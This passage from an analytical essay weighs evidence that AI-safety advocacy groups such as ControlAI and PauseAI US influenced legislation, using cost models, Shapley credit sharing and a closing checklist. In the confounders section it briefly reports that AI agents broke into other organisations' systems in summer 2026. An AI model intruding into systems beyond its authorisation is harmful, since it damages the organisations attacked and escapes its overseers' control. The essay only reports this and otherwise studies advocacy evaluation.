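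*Writing Your Representatives* tries to estimate something closer to a change in the law. Its model multiplies the effect of each message on a legislator's vote by the number of legislators and by the chance that a small shift in votes changes the result. The model uses cautious estimates of each message's effect, smaller than those in the two experiments. By its estimate, changing one result takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, each using roughly $26 of a volunteer's time. The median cost of changing one result in Michigan is $440,000, but the mean is $130,000, because the model averages results per dollar and a small chance of very cheap success pulls the cost down.

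FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* uses an automated forecaster to estimate what a donation would change. For ControlAI, the target was 250 current legislators from Europe, Britain, Canada or Japan listed as supporters by the end of 2028. For PauseAI US, it was ten members of Congress who had signed its public letter. The forecasts can't be used to rank the two groups because the targets differ too much in difficulty and value. FutureSearch is also advertising its own product. But it usefully reports that an ordinary AI agent, given the ControlAI question, accepted the group's claimed totals and treated lgonza's evaluation as independent despite the disclaimer at the top.

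| Source | What the money buys | Estimate | Range or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing Your Representatives* | One changed vote result in Michigan | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
| *Writing Your Representatives* | One changed vote result in California | $3.1 million | $220,000 to $27 million |
| *Writing Your Representatives* | One changed vote result in Congress | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million |
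| FutureSearch | A better chance that ControlAI reaches 250 legislators | From 39% to 70% for $1 million | Automated forecast, not yet tested |
| FutureSearch | A better chance that ten members of Congress sign PauseAI US's letter | From 7% to 15% for $450,000 | Automated forecast, not yet tested |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | 10% chance for $50 million a year | "Mostly by gut feeling" |

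The last entry comes from a footnote that a commenter quoted under ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. The commenter asked for evidence that the group's earlier forecasts had been accurate, which a donor could reasonably want. The ranges for changing a vote span more than a factor of 100, but a donor can at least see from them how uncertain the estimates are.

### How two groups can claim the same success

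Even with perfect information, groups that need each other can honestly claim more credit in total than there is to share. Suppose a bill has no chance of passing if nobody campaigns for it, a 20% chance if only insiders do, a 5% chance if only outsiders do, and a 50% chance if both do.

Without the insiders, the chance would fall from 50% to 5%, so they can claim to have added 45 percentage points. Without the outsiders, it would fall to 20%, so they can claim 30. Both claims are right, but they add up to 75 points, while the campaign achieved only 50.

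The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the groups might have arrived. The insiders add 20 points if they come first and 45 if they come second, for an average of 32.5. The outsiders add 5 if they come first and 30 if they come second, for an average of 17.5, so the two shares add up to 50.

Suppose instead that the outsiders offend legislators, and the chance with both groups at work is only 10%. The outsiders still add 5 points if they come first, but they subtract 10 if they come second, so their average share is minus 2.5 points.

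| | Both together reach 50% | Both together reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lost without insiders | 45 | 5 |
| Lost without outsiders | 30 | −10 |
| Insiders' Shapley share | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| Outsiders' Shapley share | 17.5 | −2.5 |

The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it can mislead a donor. If the insiders are certain to campaign anyway, funding the outsiders adds 30 points in the first case and subtracts 10 in the second, and neither number matches the outsiders' share of the credit.

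A real bill passes or fails once, so nobody observes all four probabilities. An experiment could estimate something similar for individual legislators by randomly giving some a briefing, some messages from constituents, some both and some neither. If the two tactics together had a larger effect on legislators' positions than the sum of their separate effects, that would be direct evidence for dividing roles.

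ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and the group estimates that these directly produced only five to ten signatures. That estimate would not count an email that persuaded an MP to accept a briefing, even if the briefing would not have happened without it.

### What else was going on

AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, which complicates almost every claim about what caused later events. A senator who began to support binding rules that September may have been influenced by the safety groups' letter, the news or both. Dates can rule out some explanations. The Hugging Face break-in in July can't account for ControlAI's 125 signatures, which it had by May, or for the Illinois legislature's vote for audits, which also came before the break-in.

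General concern about AI is harder to separate from advocacy because the concern grew over several years. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes the danger as moving from a fringe concern to a mainstream political priority in under three years. It cites a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Many legislators might have taken up the subject even if no advocate had visited them.

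A comparison group would help show whether briefing legislators made a difference. Suppose support for AI rules rises from 10% to 40% among legislators a group has briefed, and from 10% to 25% among similar legislators it hasn't. The briefings then account for at most 15 of the 30 points, and perhaps fewer, because legislators who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic to begin with. About half of the legislators who met ControlAI before supporting it went on to sign, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have signed anyway.

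A group that plans to contact every legislator could largely solve this problem, at very little cost, by contacting them in random order and comparing those already contacted with those still waiting. The comparison might underestimate the effect if waiting legislators heard about the campaign from colleagues, which ControlAI hopes will happen.

An evaluator can also overcorrect by treating all public concern as background, which gives too little credit to the outsiders whose job was to create it. Advocates caused some of the rise in concern, for example by organising the 2023 statement on extinction risk that leading researchers and company heads signed.

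Groups can also improve their record by joining fights that others are already winning. Everyone who opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws could claim some credit for the 99–1 vote against it, and super PACs can raise their election win rates by backing safe candidates. The best protection is to estimate the chance of success before the group joins. Without such an estimate, an evaluator can at least check how many votes the bill had when the group joined and ask which fights the group lost.

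### From a lecture at Harvard to a law

A talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 illustrates the gap between changing beliefs and changing the law. Nate Soares of MIRI argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event.

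Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Estimates changed most among people who knew only a little about the subject, by about 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

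The rise is too consistent to be chance, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. They ran the event they were evaluating, had no comparison group and didn't survey the audience again weeks later.

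They also didn't measure whether anyone took action. If the whole audience reacted like the 89, about 59 people became more worried, and if a tenth of those wrote to a state legislator, which is a generous assumption, they would have sent six messages. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing one result in a medium-sized state legislature takes about 17,000 messages. At that rate, six messages would have less than a 0.05% chance of changing the result of a vote, and a governor could still veto the bill.

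That calculation could be far too low if one listener was a senator's adviser or a future donor. A public talk may also help later, by making a subsequent briefing easier. Both are plausible, but each would need its own evidence, such as an adviser who remembers the talk and can say what they did next.

### A checklist for claims of influence

Few groups could answer all of these questions well, but a group that can't answer the first three has little basis for claiming it changed a law.

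- **What changed?** A signature, a debate, an amendment and a law are very different results, and the claim should name the one the group has evidence for.
- **Did the group act first?** Its request should come before the change, and before the official had decided to make it.
- **How likely was the result anyway?** An estimate from before the group got involved is much better than one from after the vote.
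- **What else happened at the time?** An accident, an election or a shift in public opinion may explain the result as well as the campaign does.
- **Who else worked on it?** If every group claims everything that would have been lost without it, the claims can add up to more than the whole.
- **Who confirms the story?** An opponent who blames the group for a defeat is more convincing than an ally who thanks it.
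- **Did the group make things harder for anyone?** A protest that wins one legislator may cost another group two.
- **Where are the failures?** A group that publishes its lost fights and its old forecasts gives outsiders a way to check its judgement.
- **Which assumption matters most?** If changing one guess makes the result a hundred times larger or smaller, a donor should look at the evidence for that guess before looking at the total.
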